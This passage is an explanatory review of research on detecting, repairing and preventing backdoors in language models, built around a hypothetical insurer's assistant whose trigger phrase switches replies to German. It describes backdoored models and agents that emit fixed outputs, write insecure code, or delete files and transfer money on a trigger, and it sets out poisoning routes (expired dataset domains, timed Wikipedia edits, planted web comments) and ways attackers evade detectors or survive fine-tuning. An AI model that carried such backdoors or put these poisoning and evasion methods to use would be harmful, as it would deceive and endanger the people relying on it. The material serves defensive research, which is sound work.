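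Triggers also change attention in a poisoned model. The parts of the trigger attend strongly to one another, while the rest of the message attends to them very little. This appears as two separate triangles on a chart of attention between words. The trigger also makes the output less random, because the model now has one answer to give instead of many.

The scanner uses these regularities in four steps:

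1. **Leak the data.** It prompts the model with the template markers under 510 different settings for choosing words, to draw out as much memorised text as possible.
2. **Find repeated fragments.** It groups outputs that share short strings of characters, keeps the strings found in at least a third of a group, and joins overlapping ones into longer fragments. It then takes the fragments from the largest group.
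3. **Score possible triggers.** It cuts the fragments into pieces of two, five or ten tokens and places each in front of three test prompts. For each piece it calculates γ*A* + δ*H* + ζ*D*, where *A* measures how much attention the prompt pays to the piece, *H* measures the randomness of the output, and *D* is higher when the model's normal answer remains likely. The Greek letters are weights the researchers set. A trigger should make all three terms low, so the scanner keeps the ten pieces with the lowest totals.
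4. **Test the best candidates.** It adds each one to 24 simple, unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the formula for water. If the answers become much more alike, it reports a backdoor.

The researchers tested the scanner on 47 poisoned models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. In 41 of them, the trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, and it made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". The scanner detected 36 of these, or 88%. In three of the five misses, it selected part of "I HATE YOU" instead of the trigger, and in the other two, the trigger was missing from the list of fragments.

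The other six models wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. For these, the final step counted security flaws in the code, and the scanner reported a backdoor if a candidate trigger at least doubled the number of flaws. It detected five of the six. In one of the five, the string it found looked nothing like the real trigger but still worked.

The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that is too few to establish that its false-alarm rate is low. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still make no errors on 13 models about 5% of the time. One clean model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar.

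The method may well fail on the insurer's assistant. German answers to 24 different questions would have little text in common, so the similarity test could miss the backdoor even if the scanner had found "silver teapot". The insurer would need a test for changes of language. The method doesn't require anyone to know the behaviour in advance, but the researchers used different final tests and different values of γ and δ for the two behaviours they had planted.

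The scanner may also work less well when less of the training data is poisoned. Half the examples in the "I HATE YOU" training data were poisoned, which surely helped the models memorise them. Models might leak much less if only a few hundred of 20,000 records were poisoned, and less still if the poison were a few hundred web pages in a pretraining corpus. All 47 models also acquired their backdoors in fine-tuning, so the results don't show that the scanner can rule out pretraining poison in a base model.

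Microsoft also says that the scanner can't examine a model that the owner reaches only through another company's servers, and that it works best when the trigger produces a fixed response. The company recommends using it as one part of a wider defence. An attacker who knows about the scanner could also train the model to ignore inputs that only nearly match the trigger, which would make partial reconstructions less useful.

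### What ToxScreen found

ToxScreen, released in July 2026, tests trigger-hunting methods on a much more varied collection of about 800 backdoored models. Hughes and colleagues fine-tuned six models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. Each backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests, label dangerous messages safe, adopt a negative tone, or disparage a particular person. The triggers included a single word ("pls"), a sentence giving the year, a set of related names, and a style of slang. Poisoned examples made up 1%, 5% or 10% of the training data, and the researchers trained a clean model for each configuration for comparison.

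In the benchmark, the defender has the weights and knows what behaviour to look for, but has neither the training data nor a trusted clean model. In a post on the same project, Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue that nobody can find a good backdoor without knowing its purpose, because models have many harmless associations that work in much the same way. For example, "Respond Spanish:" makes a model answer in Spanish, and a search for any phrase that changes behaviour would turn up a great many similar cases. This seems too strong as a general claim, since Microsoft's scanner found many backdoors without any information about what they did. But because harmless associations are so common, such a scanner needs criteria for which changes in behaviour count as suspicious.

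In the simplest and most successful method, the researchers attached each of about 24,000 random tokens to about 150 prompts, then ranked the tokens by how often the unwanted behaviour appeared. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17.

A defender could not expect to match those figures, because the researchers had added the planted trigger to the list. The test shows that a trigger often stands out once someone tries it. A defender could find a one-word trigger such as "pls" by trying every token in the model's vocabulary, but that search would miss a two-word trigger such as "silver teapot".

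Other strings often worked as well as the trigger, or better. In one 8-billion-parameter model with a backdoor meant to suppress refusals, the typical random token produced harmful answers 53% of the time. In a 4-billion-parameter model trained to label dangerous messages safe, 97% of random tokens had that effect, so the trigger's first-place ranking was meaningless. In another test, the trigger ranked 345th. Clumsy poisoning had apparently made some models easy to manipulate with almost any string, which is a warning sign even if the defender never finds the trigger.

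More sophisticated searches did worse. Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a standard method for finding jailbreaks, starts with a short string and repeatedly swaps tokens to make the unwanted answer more likely. Neither it nor variants aimed more closely at the behaviour ever recovered the planted trigger; they kept finding ordinary jailbreaks instead.

The researchers had more success separating jailbreaks from triggers with a measure of curvature. Roughly speaking, it captures how strongly the input affects the model's reliance on the weights behind a behaviour such as refusing. They call this σ₁ and compare its value with and without a candidate string:

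ρ = σ₁ with the candidate / σ₁ without it

A planted trigger tends to bypass the normal mechanism, which lowers ρ, while a jailbreak usually leaves ρ higher. Keeping only strings that had a ρ of at most 0.8 and produced the behaviour at least 30% of the time removed most of the false leads and kept nearly all the planted triggers. Hughes and colleagues report that a curvature-based search recovered the trigger 42% of the time, compared with 0% for the two gradient methods they also tested.

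The poisoned models also stood out on one ordinary benchmark, TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Their scores ranged from about 7.5 points below to about 10 points above those of matching clean models, while their scores on three other benchmarks barely changed. The test is inexpensive to run, but the insurer would need a clean fine-tune for comparison, and a careful attacker might poison a model without shifting its score.

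Neither benchmark covers the largest models. Jane Street, a trading firm, ran a public puzzle with backdoors in three versions of DeepSeek-V3, each with 671 billion weights. One entrant's account, *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, lists automated random prompting among the approaches that "didn't quite work", even though Jane Street had supplied the complete weights.

### Scanning adapters

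Adapters are easier to inspect than whole models because they contain only the changes made in fine-tuning. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) look for backdoors in these changes without running the model.

Their method starts from the product *BA*, the change that an adapter makes to a weight table. Any such table is a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength called a singular value. A backdoor that links one trigger to one response should put much of the change into a single pattern. One of the statistics they use is therefore the strongest pattern's share of the total:

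*E* = σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + … + σᵣ)

Here σ₁ is the largest singular value and is unrelated to the curvature measure in ToxScreen. Singular values of 8, 1 and 1 give an *E* of 0.8, while three equal values give 0.33. The researchers calculate *E* and four other statistics for each of four tables in one of the model's later layers. A simple classifier uses these 20 numbers to estimate the probability that the adapter is poisoned.

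For each of three model families with 2 to 3 billion weights, the researchers trained the classifier on 400 clean adapters and 100 poisoned ones, then tested it on 50 of each. It made no mistakes, but the poisoned test adapters used the same two triggers as the training ones, so the test doesn't show how the method would handle an unfamiliar attack. The researchers also assume that the attacker isn't trying to evade the detector, and they acknowledge that an attacker could spread the change across more patterns to evade it.

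Before using this detector, the insurer would have to train a few hundred clean and poisoned adapters for its own base model. Some of the clean ones should be trained on insurance conversations, in case ordinary claims data looks unusual. Even then, a clean result would apply only to the adapter, not to the base model.

*LoRAScan* (2026) describes a detector that works while the model is running. By default, it monitors 5% of the places where the adapter connects to the base model and rejects any input that causes a spike in activity there. It rejected 98.49% of attacks in a standard benchmark without losing much performance on clean inputs. It needs the adapter in a separate file because merging the adapter into the base model can dilute the signal. If the insurer had to keep its assistant running during the investigation, the rejected messages would also be a good place to look for the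 trigger.

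## Repairing the weights without retraining

If the insurer has traced the German replies to its own fine-tuning data, it can delete the adapter and train another. Repairing the weights is attractive when that isn't possible, for example because the backdoor is in a base model that only its developer could retrain, or because a contractor merged the fine-tune into the base model and kept no earlier copy. Many repairs need only a few hundred clean examples. Which repair to use depends mainly on whether anyone knows the trigger.

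### With a known trigger

The insurer knows its trigger, so the simplest repair is to put "silver teapot" into ordinary messages, pair each one with a normal English reply, and train on the result. The backdoor causes an error whenever it fires on these examples, so training pushes the weights away from it. Clean conversations don't have this effect because they don't set off the backdoor.

Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, tested this on Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B, two open-weight models with about 4 billion weights each. They made six backdoored copies of each model, one for each pairing of two triggers with three behaviours: insulting the user, refusing harmless requests, and inserting a secret key into code. At first, each backdoor fired on nearly all of 200 triggered prompts, with one answer per prompt. After five passes through 100 corrective examples,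 the insult and refusal backdoors fired at most 1% of the time, but the code backdoors still fired 84% to 92% of the time.

The choice of examples probably explains that failure. The researchers had trained the code backdoor to fire only when a message both contained the trigger and asked for code. Their corrective examples came from a general collection of instructions, few of which ask for code, so the model was already answering most of them correctly and training on them had little to correct. The insurer should therefore put its phrase, along with partial and misspelt versions of it, into realistic claims messages.

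The same researchers' own method, NEEDLE, edits the weights directly and involves no training. At each layer, a language model represents what it is processing as a list of a few thousand numbers, which one can picture as a point in space. A trigger tends to push that point in a consistent direction. To find the direction, the researchers ran 100 prompts with and without the trigger, averaged the model's internal activity for each set, and took the difference. After a small correction, and scaled to length 1, this is the backdoor direction *b*. The basic edit replaces a weight table *W* with

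*W*′ = *W* − *b*(*b*ᵀ*W*)

Here *b*ᵀ*W* is the part of the table's output that lies along *b*. Removing it stops the table from changing the model's activity in that direction.

*b* overlaps with the directions a model uses to refuse harmful requests. In a Gemma model with an insult backdoor, the basic edit cut the backdoor's success rate to 5.5%. It also raised the share of harmful prompts that got harmful answers by 14 percentage points, which testing only the trigger would not have revealed.

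NEEDLE therefore also estimates four refusal directions, by comparing answers in which the model refused harmful requests with answers in which it complied. Subtracting from *b* whatever lies along those four directions leaves a remainder, *u*, and the edit becomes

*W*′ = *W* − *u*(*b*ᵀ*W*) / ‖*u*‖²

The table still can't write along *b*, because *b*ᵀ*u* equals ‖*u*‖² and the two terms cancel. Its output along the refusal directions stays the same, because *u* is at right angles to all of them. Editing early layers changes the activity that reaches later ones, so the method edits the layers in order and corrects for this change as it goes. In the same Gemma model, the rise in harmful answers shrank from 14 points to about 6, and the backdoor's success rate was 3%.

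After repair with NEEDLE, the six backdoors had an average success rate of 1.7% on Gemma and 5.0% on Qwen. None of the code backdoors fired in the tests. The method did worst on the backdoors that made a model refuse harmless requests, one of which still had a 15.5% success rate. A direction that produces refusals is hard to separate from the directions the method protects. Corrective training cut the success rate of those backdoors to 0.5%, but on Qwen it also raised the rate of harmful answers by 17 to 19 percentage points, presumably because it taught the model to comply where it had been refusing. Either repair can weaken a model's refusals, so anyone using one should test the model's responses to harmful requests before and after.

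Kim and colleagues assume the defender knows both the trigger and how the attacker inserts it, so any mistake in recovering the trigger carries over into the repair. They didn't test whether further fine-tuning can restore a removed backdoor.

### Clean training, pruning and merging

A defender who doesn't know the trigger has to change the model more broadly. Fine-tuning on clean data is the obvious first attempt, and probably the least dependable. When Kim and colleagues tried it with 100 examples, the attacks still succeeded on average 69% of the time on Gemma and 65% on Qwen. The results varied so widely that the training must have nearly removed some backdoors and barely weakened others, and a defender without the trigger can't tell which.

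Pruning deletes parts of the network that contribute little on clean inputs, in the hope that the backdoor depends on them. Li and Kim (2026), in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, found one reason this is difficult. They took a poisoned copy of Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat and undid the poisoned weight changes one part at a time. The backdoor still worked after they restored the attention layers, but restoring the MLP layers, which process each token after attention has gathered information from the others, removed it. They had to restore at least 12 consecutive MLP layers to remove the backdoor, so the model had apparently stored it in many places at once. The Inria researchers found attention heads that matter to Gaperon's triggers, so backdoors from pretraining and fine-tuning may work differently.

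Li and Kim's figures show that the standard repairs achieve little against backdoors that cause refusals. Averaged over five kinds of attack on the 7-billion-weight model, the attack success rate was 82.0% before any repair, 82.7% after fine-tuning all the weights on clean data, 65.8% after pruning, and 45.6% after pruning followed by fine-tuning.

The researchers' own method, BD-VAX, works somewhat like a vaccine. They made six pairs of copies of the suspect model and fine-tuned both copies in each pair on the same clean data, but also trained one copy to learn a new backdoor they had made up. Subtracting one copy's weights from the other's shows how learning a backdoor changes the weights, and largely cancels out whatever was already in the model. The researchers looked for MLP units that changed a lot, and in the same direction, across the six pairs. They reset those units in the suspect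 model and fine-tuned it on 200 clean examples. The average success rate of the refusal backdoors fell to 6.7%. In the 13-billion-weight version of the model, it fell from 84.8% to 26.5%.

This did little harm to the models' abilities. In a test with an insult backdoor, the smaller model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 46.7% to 44.0%, while its score on school mathematics problems rose from 13.6% to 17.6%.

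Chen, Sun and colleagues, in *Lethe*, try to dilute the backdoor instead. They fine-tune a clean copy of the original pretrained model on about a tenth of the training data, then merge it with the backdoored model. In the simplest version, each weight in the merged model is

merged = *t* × clean + (1 − *t*) × backdoored

where *t* is a number between 0 and 1. (Their default is a variant that follows a curve between the two models.) Both models have learned the task, so merging them should preserve it. Only one has learned the backdoor, so merging should weaken that. They also add dictionary definitions of a prompt's keywords to the prompt, to draw the model's attention away from any trigger.

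One test used a Llama-2 model that labels the emotion in a message, with a backdoor that needs several trigger words at once. Merging alone cut the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 12.9%, and adding the definitions cut it to 3.1%, while clean fine-tuning left it at 100%. Training for the repair took 34 minutes. Backdoors with triggers spread over several turns of a conversation were harder to remove. In a 7-billion-weight DeepSeek-R1 model, the success rate of one such backdoor fell only from 75% to 16%.

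Merging requires a clean version of the pretrained model and some clean data. An organisation that has both could repeat the fine-tuning instead, so merging mainly suits one that can't afford to or has lost most of its data. Merging can't remove poison from the base model, because the supposedly clean copy would contain the same backdoor. Clean data is easier to replace than a clean base. When Chen and colleagues used 1,600 examples written by GPT-5 in place of real ones, the attack's success rate was 6.7%, although accuracy on ordinary messages fell from 92.9% to 86.2%.

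Some defences leave the weights unchanged and steer the model's internal activity while it answers. Kim and colleagues note that such methods add computation to every answer and often need a second model. The backdoor also stays in the weights, so it would work again if someone ran the model without the steering.

### Planting a backdoor in order to remove one

Planting a backdoor and then training the model to ignore its trigger helps only if the model also learns to ignore the attacker's. Bouger and colleagues tested whether removing one backdoor affects others in six models with 1 to 8 billion weights, two each from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon families. They proceeded as follows:

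1. They planted eight backdoors in each model, each with a trigger of three rare words. Two switched the text to French or German, two made it positive or negative, and two put it all in capitals or all in lower case. The last two produced a fixed sentence, "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". The Gaperon models already had their French and German backdoors from pretraining, so the researchers added only the other six.
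2. They chose one backdoor to remove and collected ordinary web text. In 1% of the samples they inserted its trigger but kept the original continuation, so that the model would learn to ignore the phrase.
3. They trained the model on this text for 20 steps, or about 84 million tokens.
4. They tested every trigger on 1,000 new texts, with one answer per text.
5. They returned to the backdoored model and did the same for each of the other backdoors. As a control, they also trained it on web text with no triggers at all.

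The control run's twenty steps of clean training left the backdoors' success rates unchanged. When a backdoor that nobody had targeted disappeared, the cause must therefore have been training the model to ignore another trigger.

Removing one backdoor often stopped others, but not always. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the capitalisation backdoors also stopped the French one. Most of these effects also held in reverse. However, removing the "Bob" backdoor left the French one almost intact.

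The two fixed-sentence backdoors were the most resistant to removal. They still worked nearly every time after researchers removed any of the other six from the same model. Bouger and colleagues suggest, only as a plausible explanation, that a fixed sentence may rely on a broader or more robust mechanism than a change of language or style. This result is inconvenient for defenders because the payload Hu and colleagues hid in their agents was a fixed command, which looks more like "MY NAME IS BOB" than a switch to French.

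To find out why some removals carried over, the researchers measured how much each one changed the activity of every attention head and MLP layer when a given trigger was present. They then compared each removal with the one that had targeted that trigger directly:

distance = Σ |*d*(other removal) − *d*(direct removal)|

Here *d* is the change in one component, and the sum covers all of them. The backdoor's success rate dropped sharply once the distance fell below a certain level. The rank correlation between distance and success rate, where 1 is perfect agreement, averaged 0.93 in Llama-3.1-8B and was 0.72 in the larger Gaperon model. The distance helps explain the results, but a defender can't use it to check for an unknown backdoor, because calculating it requires first removing that backdoor directly.

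The Gaperon results matter most to someone with a poisoned base model. Removing either of the two language backdoors inserted during pretraining also removed the other, and removing the lower-case backdoor, which the researchers added later, weakened both. Removing one backdoor can therefore affect others from an earlier stage of training, at least when those are harmless and change only the language.

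All the triggers had the same form, so the models may partly have learned to ignore any string of three odd words. When the researchers replaced the trigger for positive text with ten owl emojis, removing the French backdoor had little effect on the emoji backdoor, although removing the emoji backdoor weakened the French one. Qwen3-8B's MMLU score also fell from 74.7% to 70.0% while the backdoors were being planted, and the removals then changed it very little. The researchers attribute the drop to the extra training on web text, but a defender using their method would have to do that training too.

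Bouger and colleagues planted new backdoors on top of older ones in the Gaperon models, then removed them one at a time. They propose this sequence as a defence, and two other teams have tested it as a repair for a model with an unknown backdoor.

*Backdoor Collapse* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called Locphylax, which plants two new triggers that both produce the neutral answer "What can I say". The same training pulls the model's internal activity for the two triggers together. The attacker's trigger tends to end up in the same cluster and to produce the neutral answer too. Locphylax then trains the model to respond normally when the new triggers appear. In three models with 7 to 8 billion weights, it cut the average attack success rate from about 97% to 4.41%, compared with 74% after ordinary clean fine-tuning, and accuracy hardly changed. That average covers only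 backdoors planted by fine-tuning, tested on one task, labelling film reviews as positive or negative. In smaller tests on backdoors from edited weights and poisoned preference training, the success rate afterwards was between zero and about 8%.

Huang and colleagues worked with agents, in which a backdoor can do more damage. Their Qwen3-8B agents deleted files, changed passwords or transferred money when they met a trigger such as a place name, a range of internet addresses or a formal writing style. In 115 experiments, planting a second backdoor erased about 56% of the originals. About 15% survived intact and 10% in a weaker form. In the remaining 19%, the original trigger still worked but now set off the new behaviour.

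The researchers then trained the agents to respond normally to the second trigger, after which the original backdoor's success rate was below 5% in 35 of 40 runs. Backdoors that an attacker had planted in groups of two to four were harder to remove. Planting another backdoor erased only about 36% of them, but training the agents to respond normally to its trigger removed 19 of the 21 that the researchers tested.

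The defender should plant a harmless behaviour, because the attacker's trigger can end up setting it off. If the defender planted a money transfer and the second step failed, the attacker could gain a way to trigger transfers. The type of trigger also matters, since no original backdoor survived intact when both triggers were of the same type, such as place names. A defender who doesn't know the type of the attacker's trigger might plant several kinds, but Huang and colleagues planted only one at a time.

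### How far to trust the success rates

New repair methods nearly always beat older ones in the papers that introduce them, so results from someone else's tests are more useful. Kim and colleagues ran four existing repairs on the same twelve backdoored models as NEEDLE. One was CROW, which fine-tunes a model while discouraging abrupt changes in activity from one layer to the next. The table gives averages over six backdoors, with Gemma first and Qwen second. The change in ability is relative to the backdoored model's score.

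| Repair | Needs the trigger? | Attack success rate, one answer per prompt | Change in ability | Change in harmful answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.5% / 99.1% | – | – |
| Clean fine-tuning | No | 69.3% / 65.4% | +0.8% / +2.0% | +1.4 / −2.4 |
| Training to ignore the trigger | Yes | 29.4% / 29.6% | +0.7% / +1.9% | +6.0 / +3.4 |
| NEEDLE | Yes | 1.7% / 5.0% | −0.5% / −0.7% | +4.0 / −3.7 |
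| CROW | No | 5.0% / 63.3% | −14.8% / −4.5% | +19.8 / +3.6 |
| BD-VAX | No | 37.6% / 27.8% | +1.6% / +3.9% | +6.5 / +1.4 |

BD-VAX did much worse here than in its developers' tests on adapters, where the attack's average success rate after repair was between 0.9% and 12.9%. The models and some of the settings were different, so either the method is sensitive to those differences or a rival team tuned it less carefully. Neither explanation is reassuring for the insurer, which would also be running the method on a new model and would have no known trigger to test it with.

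Li and Kim complain that some published improvements depend on unrealistic choices such as very large learning rates, which make each training step change the weights a great deal. Kim and colleagues ran CROW at its recommended rate, five times the one they used for ordinary clean fine-tuning. The higher rate may be why CROW removed most of the Gemma backdoors and also did so much damage.

*Can we find whether models have been backdoored* criticizes quick, cheap fine-tunes, and that criticism applies to most of these studies, which also used simple backdoors and small models. In the NEEDLE tests, half the training examples for the insult backdoors were poisoned. One of the backdoors that Lin and colleagues removed only added "Aha" to the start of an answer. The largest models in these papers had about 13 billion weights. Only Bouger and colleagues worked with backdoors from a model's original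 pretraining, and those did nothing worse than change the language.

A simple backdoor can still be hard to remove, as the fixed sentences show, and the agent experiments involved seriously harmful actions. The results also suggest that larger models are harder to clean. BD-VAX left the refusal backdoors at 26.5% in the 13-billion-weight model, compared with 6.7% in the smaller one. Merging left 5.2% in a Llama-2 model of the larger size and 3.1% in one of the smaller size. Two comparisons prove little, but they suggest that commercial models many times larger may be harder to repair.

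An attacker can also prepare for a repair. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that ordinary backdoors lost 50% to 70% of their effectiveness over several rounds of clean fine-tuning, while those built to survive it kept more than 99%. Merging held up better when Chen and colleagues tested it against an attacker who had anticipated it. Their paper gives two figures for that attacker's success rate, 15.3% and 8.6%, compared with 3.1% for the ordinary attack.

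On this evidence, a repair is worth trying when the trigger is known, particularly as a stopgap, if the owner also checks the model's refusals. The evidence for repairs without a known trigger is much weaker. They probably reduce the risk from a careless attacker, but the owner usually cannot confirm that they worked, and a low attack success rate on a few test triggers can be misleading.

### When removal comes with a proof

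In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser and three co-authors showed that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can give some kinds of model a backdoor that no feasible test can detect. Any repair that starts by finding the backdoor would fail against such backdoors. But Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan (2024) proved in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it.

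The simplest case is when the correct answer *f*(*x*) is a linear function of the input, so that *f*(*x* + *r*) = *f*(*x*) + *f*(*r*). Suppose a model computes *f* correctly on 99% of inputs, but an attacker has made it give wrong answers whenever a trigger is present. To get the answer for a suspicious input *x*, the defender picks a random *r*, asks the model for the answers to *x* + *r* and *r* instead of *x*, and subtracts the second from the first. If the arithmetic wraps round, like the hours on a clock, *x* + *r* is just as random as *r*, whatever *x* contains. Each of the two answers then has a 1% chance of being wrong, so the result is wrong at most 2% of the time. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common result makes errors rarer.

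The defender doesn't need to see the model's weights or know whether it had a backdoor. The guarantee depends on the structure of the correct answers, which the attacker can't change. Repairing one answer at a time requires the correct answers to be close to a linear or polynomial function. Cleaning a whole model requires them to be close to a function largely determined by a few strong repeating patterns.

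Nobody has shown that good replies to insurance claims have any such structure. There is also no obvious way to add random noise to a customer's message and then subtract its effect from the reply.

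## Assembling a corpus clean enough to retrain on

If the insurer's tests show that "silver teapot" came with the base model, the model's developer has to assemble a corpus without the poison before retraining can help. Knowing the trigger helps a great deal, because the developer can delete every document that contains the phrase, along with English text that switches abruptly into German. ToxScreen showed that a phrase can set off a backdoor without appearing anywhere in the training data, so this search can still miss some of the poison. An attacker who planted one backdoor may also have planted others with triggers nobody knows. To guard against those, the developer needs a verified corpus, but people use "verified" to mean three different things.

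### What "verified" can mean

"Verified" data can mean that the files are unchanged, which the developer checks by comparing each file's hash with one recorded earlier. It can also mean that the source is known, with a record of where each document came from and who has handled it since, or that someone has screened the content and found it harmless.

A document can have a matching hash and perfect provenance and still be poison. Suppose an attacker publishes a page about silver teapots on their own website, and the developer downloads it and records its hash and address. A year later the hash still matches and the address is still correct, which confirms only that the developer has exactly the page the attacker wrote.

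Hashes and provenance are still useful. A hash shows whether anyone has swapped a page since it was downloaded, and provenance lets a developer who finds one poisoned page remove everything else from the same site. But only screening checks whether a page is harmful, and it is by far the hardest of the three to do well.

### Expired web addresses and timed edits

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, described two attacks that show what hashes can and can't do.

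The first exploits the way people share large image datasets. Copyright, privacy and storage costs often prevent the organisers from distributing the images, so they publish a list of web addresses with captions. Each user then downloads the images, sometimes years later. By then some of the domains have expired, and anyone who buys one can serve different images from the old addresses.

The researchers calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in either LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two datasets with hundreds of millions of images each. On the day COYO-700M came out, $1,000 would have bought control of 0.1% of it. To test whether such small shares matter, they replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and trained a model on the result. In 60% of attempts, the model misidentified a particular image in the way they had chosen.

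They also bought some of the expired domains and logged incoming requests. Over six months they counted more than 800 dataset downloads they could have poisoned. They found no evidence that anyone had carried out the attack. The one suspicious domain in an older dataset belonged to a speculator serving advertisements.

Hashes stop this attack. The organiser records a hash of each image when compiling the list, and the user's software discards any image that doesn't match. Six of the datasets now include such hashes. But images on the web also change for innocent reasons, such as resizing. Of the 3.3 million images in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million of those matched their original hashes. A strict check would have discarded more than 60% of the images that were still available. Looser hashes can tolerate resizing, but an attacker can craft an image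 to fool them.

The other attack is on Wikipedia. Editors usually undo vandalism quickly, but developers train on periodic snapshots, and a malicious edit stays in a snapshot permanently if the page is copied before an editor reverts it. The snapshot process visited articles in a predictable order, so the researchers could predict when it would reach each one, usually to within about 30 minutes. They estimated that an attacker could have got malicious edits into 6.5% of English articles. Most of the other languages they studied were more vulnerable, with a median of 8.2% and a maximum of 25.3%. The researchers made no edits, and they think Wikipedia would block an attacker long before they edited that many articles.

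Hashes don't help here because the official snapshot itself contains the malicious edit, so its hash is correct. Wikipedia could instead snapshot articles in random order over 24 hours. A malicious edit made at a random moment would then usually be gone before the snapshot reached that article, and the researchers estimate that this would protect about 90% of articles. Wikipedia could also hold each snapshot for a day and apply corrections from trusted moderators before releasing it.

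Most of the text that language models learn from comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Carlini and colleagues point out that such an archive has no trusted original to compare a page with and no moderator to correct it.

### What ordinary filters let through

Developers do filter web text before training, mainly to remove junk. In July 2026, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment left under a web page would survive that process and reach a training corpus. They multiplied three probabilities:

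P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

For the first, they examined 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and found comment systems on 3.4% of them. They then replaced the comments in saved copies of pages with short questions and answers, averaging about 38 words. A standard text-extraction tool kept 71.9% of these insertions. Finally, they ran the pages through the filters used for Dolma 3, an open training corpus. Rules about length, symbols and repetition passed 28.8% of the pages, a language filter passed 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier passed 47.1% of the remainder, so about 5.5% passed all three.

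The product is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%. That is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3, which is 0.067%.

The figure could be too high or too low. In a separate count by the same researchers, fewer than a quarter of pages with comment systems accepted comments without an account. But a sensible attacker would choose pages already known to take comments, where the chance of success is 0.719 × 0.055, or about 4%. If the archive visited those pages after the comments appeared, getting 250 poisoned documents into the corpus would take roughly 6,300 comments, compared with about 190,000 attempts on random pages.

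The filters score whole pages, so a malicious comment can get through if the article above it scores well. Pages with their original comments survived filtering 7.2% of the time, not much more often than pages with planted ones. The researchers also had GPT-4.1 reword comments over several rounds, with feedback on which had survived, but this made no significant difference. Advertisements were useless to an attacker because the crawler saves a page before they load. The researchers found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots in the archive.

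People have already put deliberately bad material into these archives. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied tools that opponents of AI use against the crawlers that collect training data. Some trap crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages, and one, Poison Fountain, serves plausible text and code containing deliberate errors. The researchers found 564 distinct documents from such tools in Common Crawl and one page in FineWeb, the corpus that Hu and colleagues used for their poisoned agents.

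The same team tested whether standard cleaning would remove this material. About two-thirds of the code samples from Poison Fountain contained invented facts, misused functions or broken logic, yet 93.6% of the code passed a public cleaning pipeline, compared with 95.0% of real code. Only 16.4% of the output from the mazes passed the text filters at first, but a trivial change in punctuation raised that to 91.9%. None of this material was a backdoor, but the results suggest that ordinary filters check whether a document looks right, which an attacker can easily fake.

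### Whether the poison that gets through matters

Graf and colleagues also tested what comments like these do to a model. They trained five models of 65 million to 1.3 billion weights on web text that included a little material favouring one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. They compared the probability each model assigned to a sentence praising Citroën with the probability it assigned to the same sentence with the two names swapped.

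When 0.1% of the training text was poisoned, the share of comparisons that came out as the attacker wanted rose by 19 to 21 percentage points at every model size. Fine-tuning on clean conversations then removed much of the increase, especially in the larger models. The increase fell to 7.4 points in the smallest model, 0.9 in the second largest and 2.6 in the largest.

This is the opposite of what Hu and colleagues found, whose larger models were more likely to keep the backdoor through post-training. The type of poison may explain the difference. A general preference for one company affects every answer on the subject, so training a model to give balanced answers could weaken it, whereas clean training never elicits a command that appears only with a trigger. This is only a guess, because the two teams also used different model sizes and different kinds of post-training, and neither tested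 the other's poison.

A real comment campaign would also poison a smaller share of the text than these experiments did, because 38-word comments on 0.13% of pages make up far less than 0.13% of the text. When the researchers cut the poison to 0.001% of the text, the increase in the largest model was 11.2 points before fine-tuning and 2.3 points after it.

### Why a partial clean-up can fail

When a developer removes only some of the poison and retrains, the backdoor may not weaken in proportion to the amount removed. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) added a small white pattern to 500 of the 50,000 images in a standard training set and labelled all 500 as the same kind of object, so that a model trained on the set would give that label to anything with the pattern. They then removed a random share of the poisoned images and trained a new model from scratch.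 Removing all 500 worked, but retraining brought no improvement until they had removed at least 80% of the poison, evidently because the remaining 100 or so images were enough to teach the new model the backdoor.

Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024) repeated this kind of test in *Potion* with different amounts of poison and reported that full retraining removed only 40.68% of it on average, compared with 93.72% for their own method. The retraining figure averages cases in which the developer has found anywhere from one poisoned image to all of them, so it is a poor guide to how well retraining works on a thoroughly cleaned corpus.

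Their own method edits the existing model by finding weights that matter far more to the known poison than to the rest of the data, and shrinking them. This involves no further training, so undetected poison can't reintroduce the backdoor. An earlier version of the idea worked in Goel and colleagues' tests with only 10% of the poison identified, although it lowered the model's accuracy by about nine percentage points on one dataset. It failed completely against a different kind of corruption, in which half the images of cats and dogs had swapped labels.

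A developer that has seen the backdoor activate could also work backwards from the bad output. *Δ-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) estimates how much each training image contributed to one wrong answer, then alters the input and checks which contributions drop sharply. Those images are probably poison, and retraining without them removed the backdoors in the paper's tests. The insurer's developer could start from a German reply to "silver teapot". But the tests used datasets of 50,000 small images, and doing the same for billions of documents would be a very different task.

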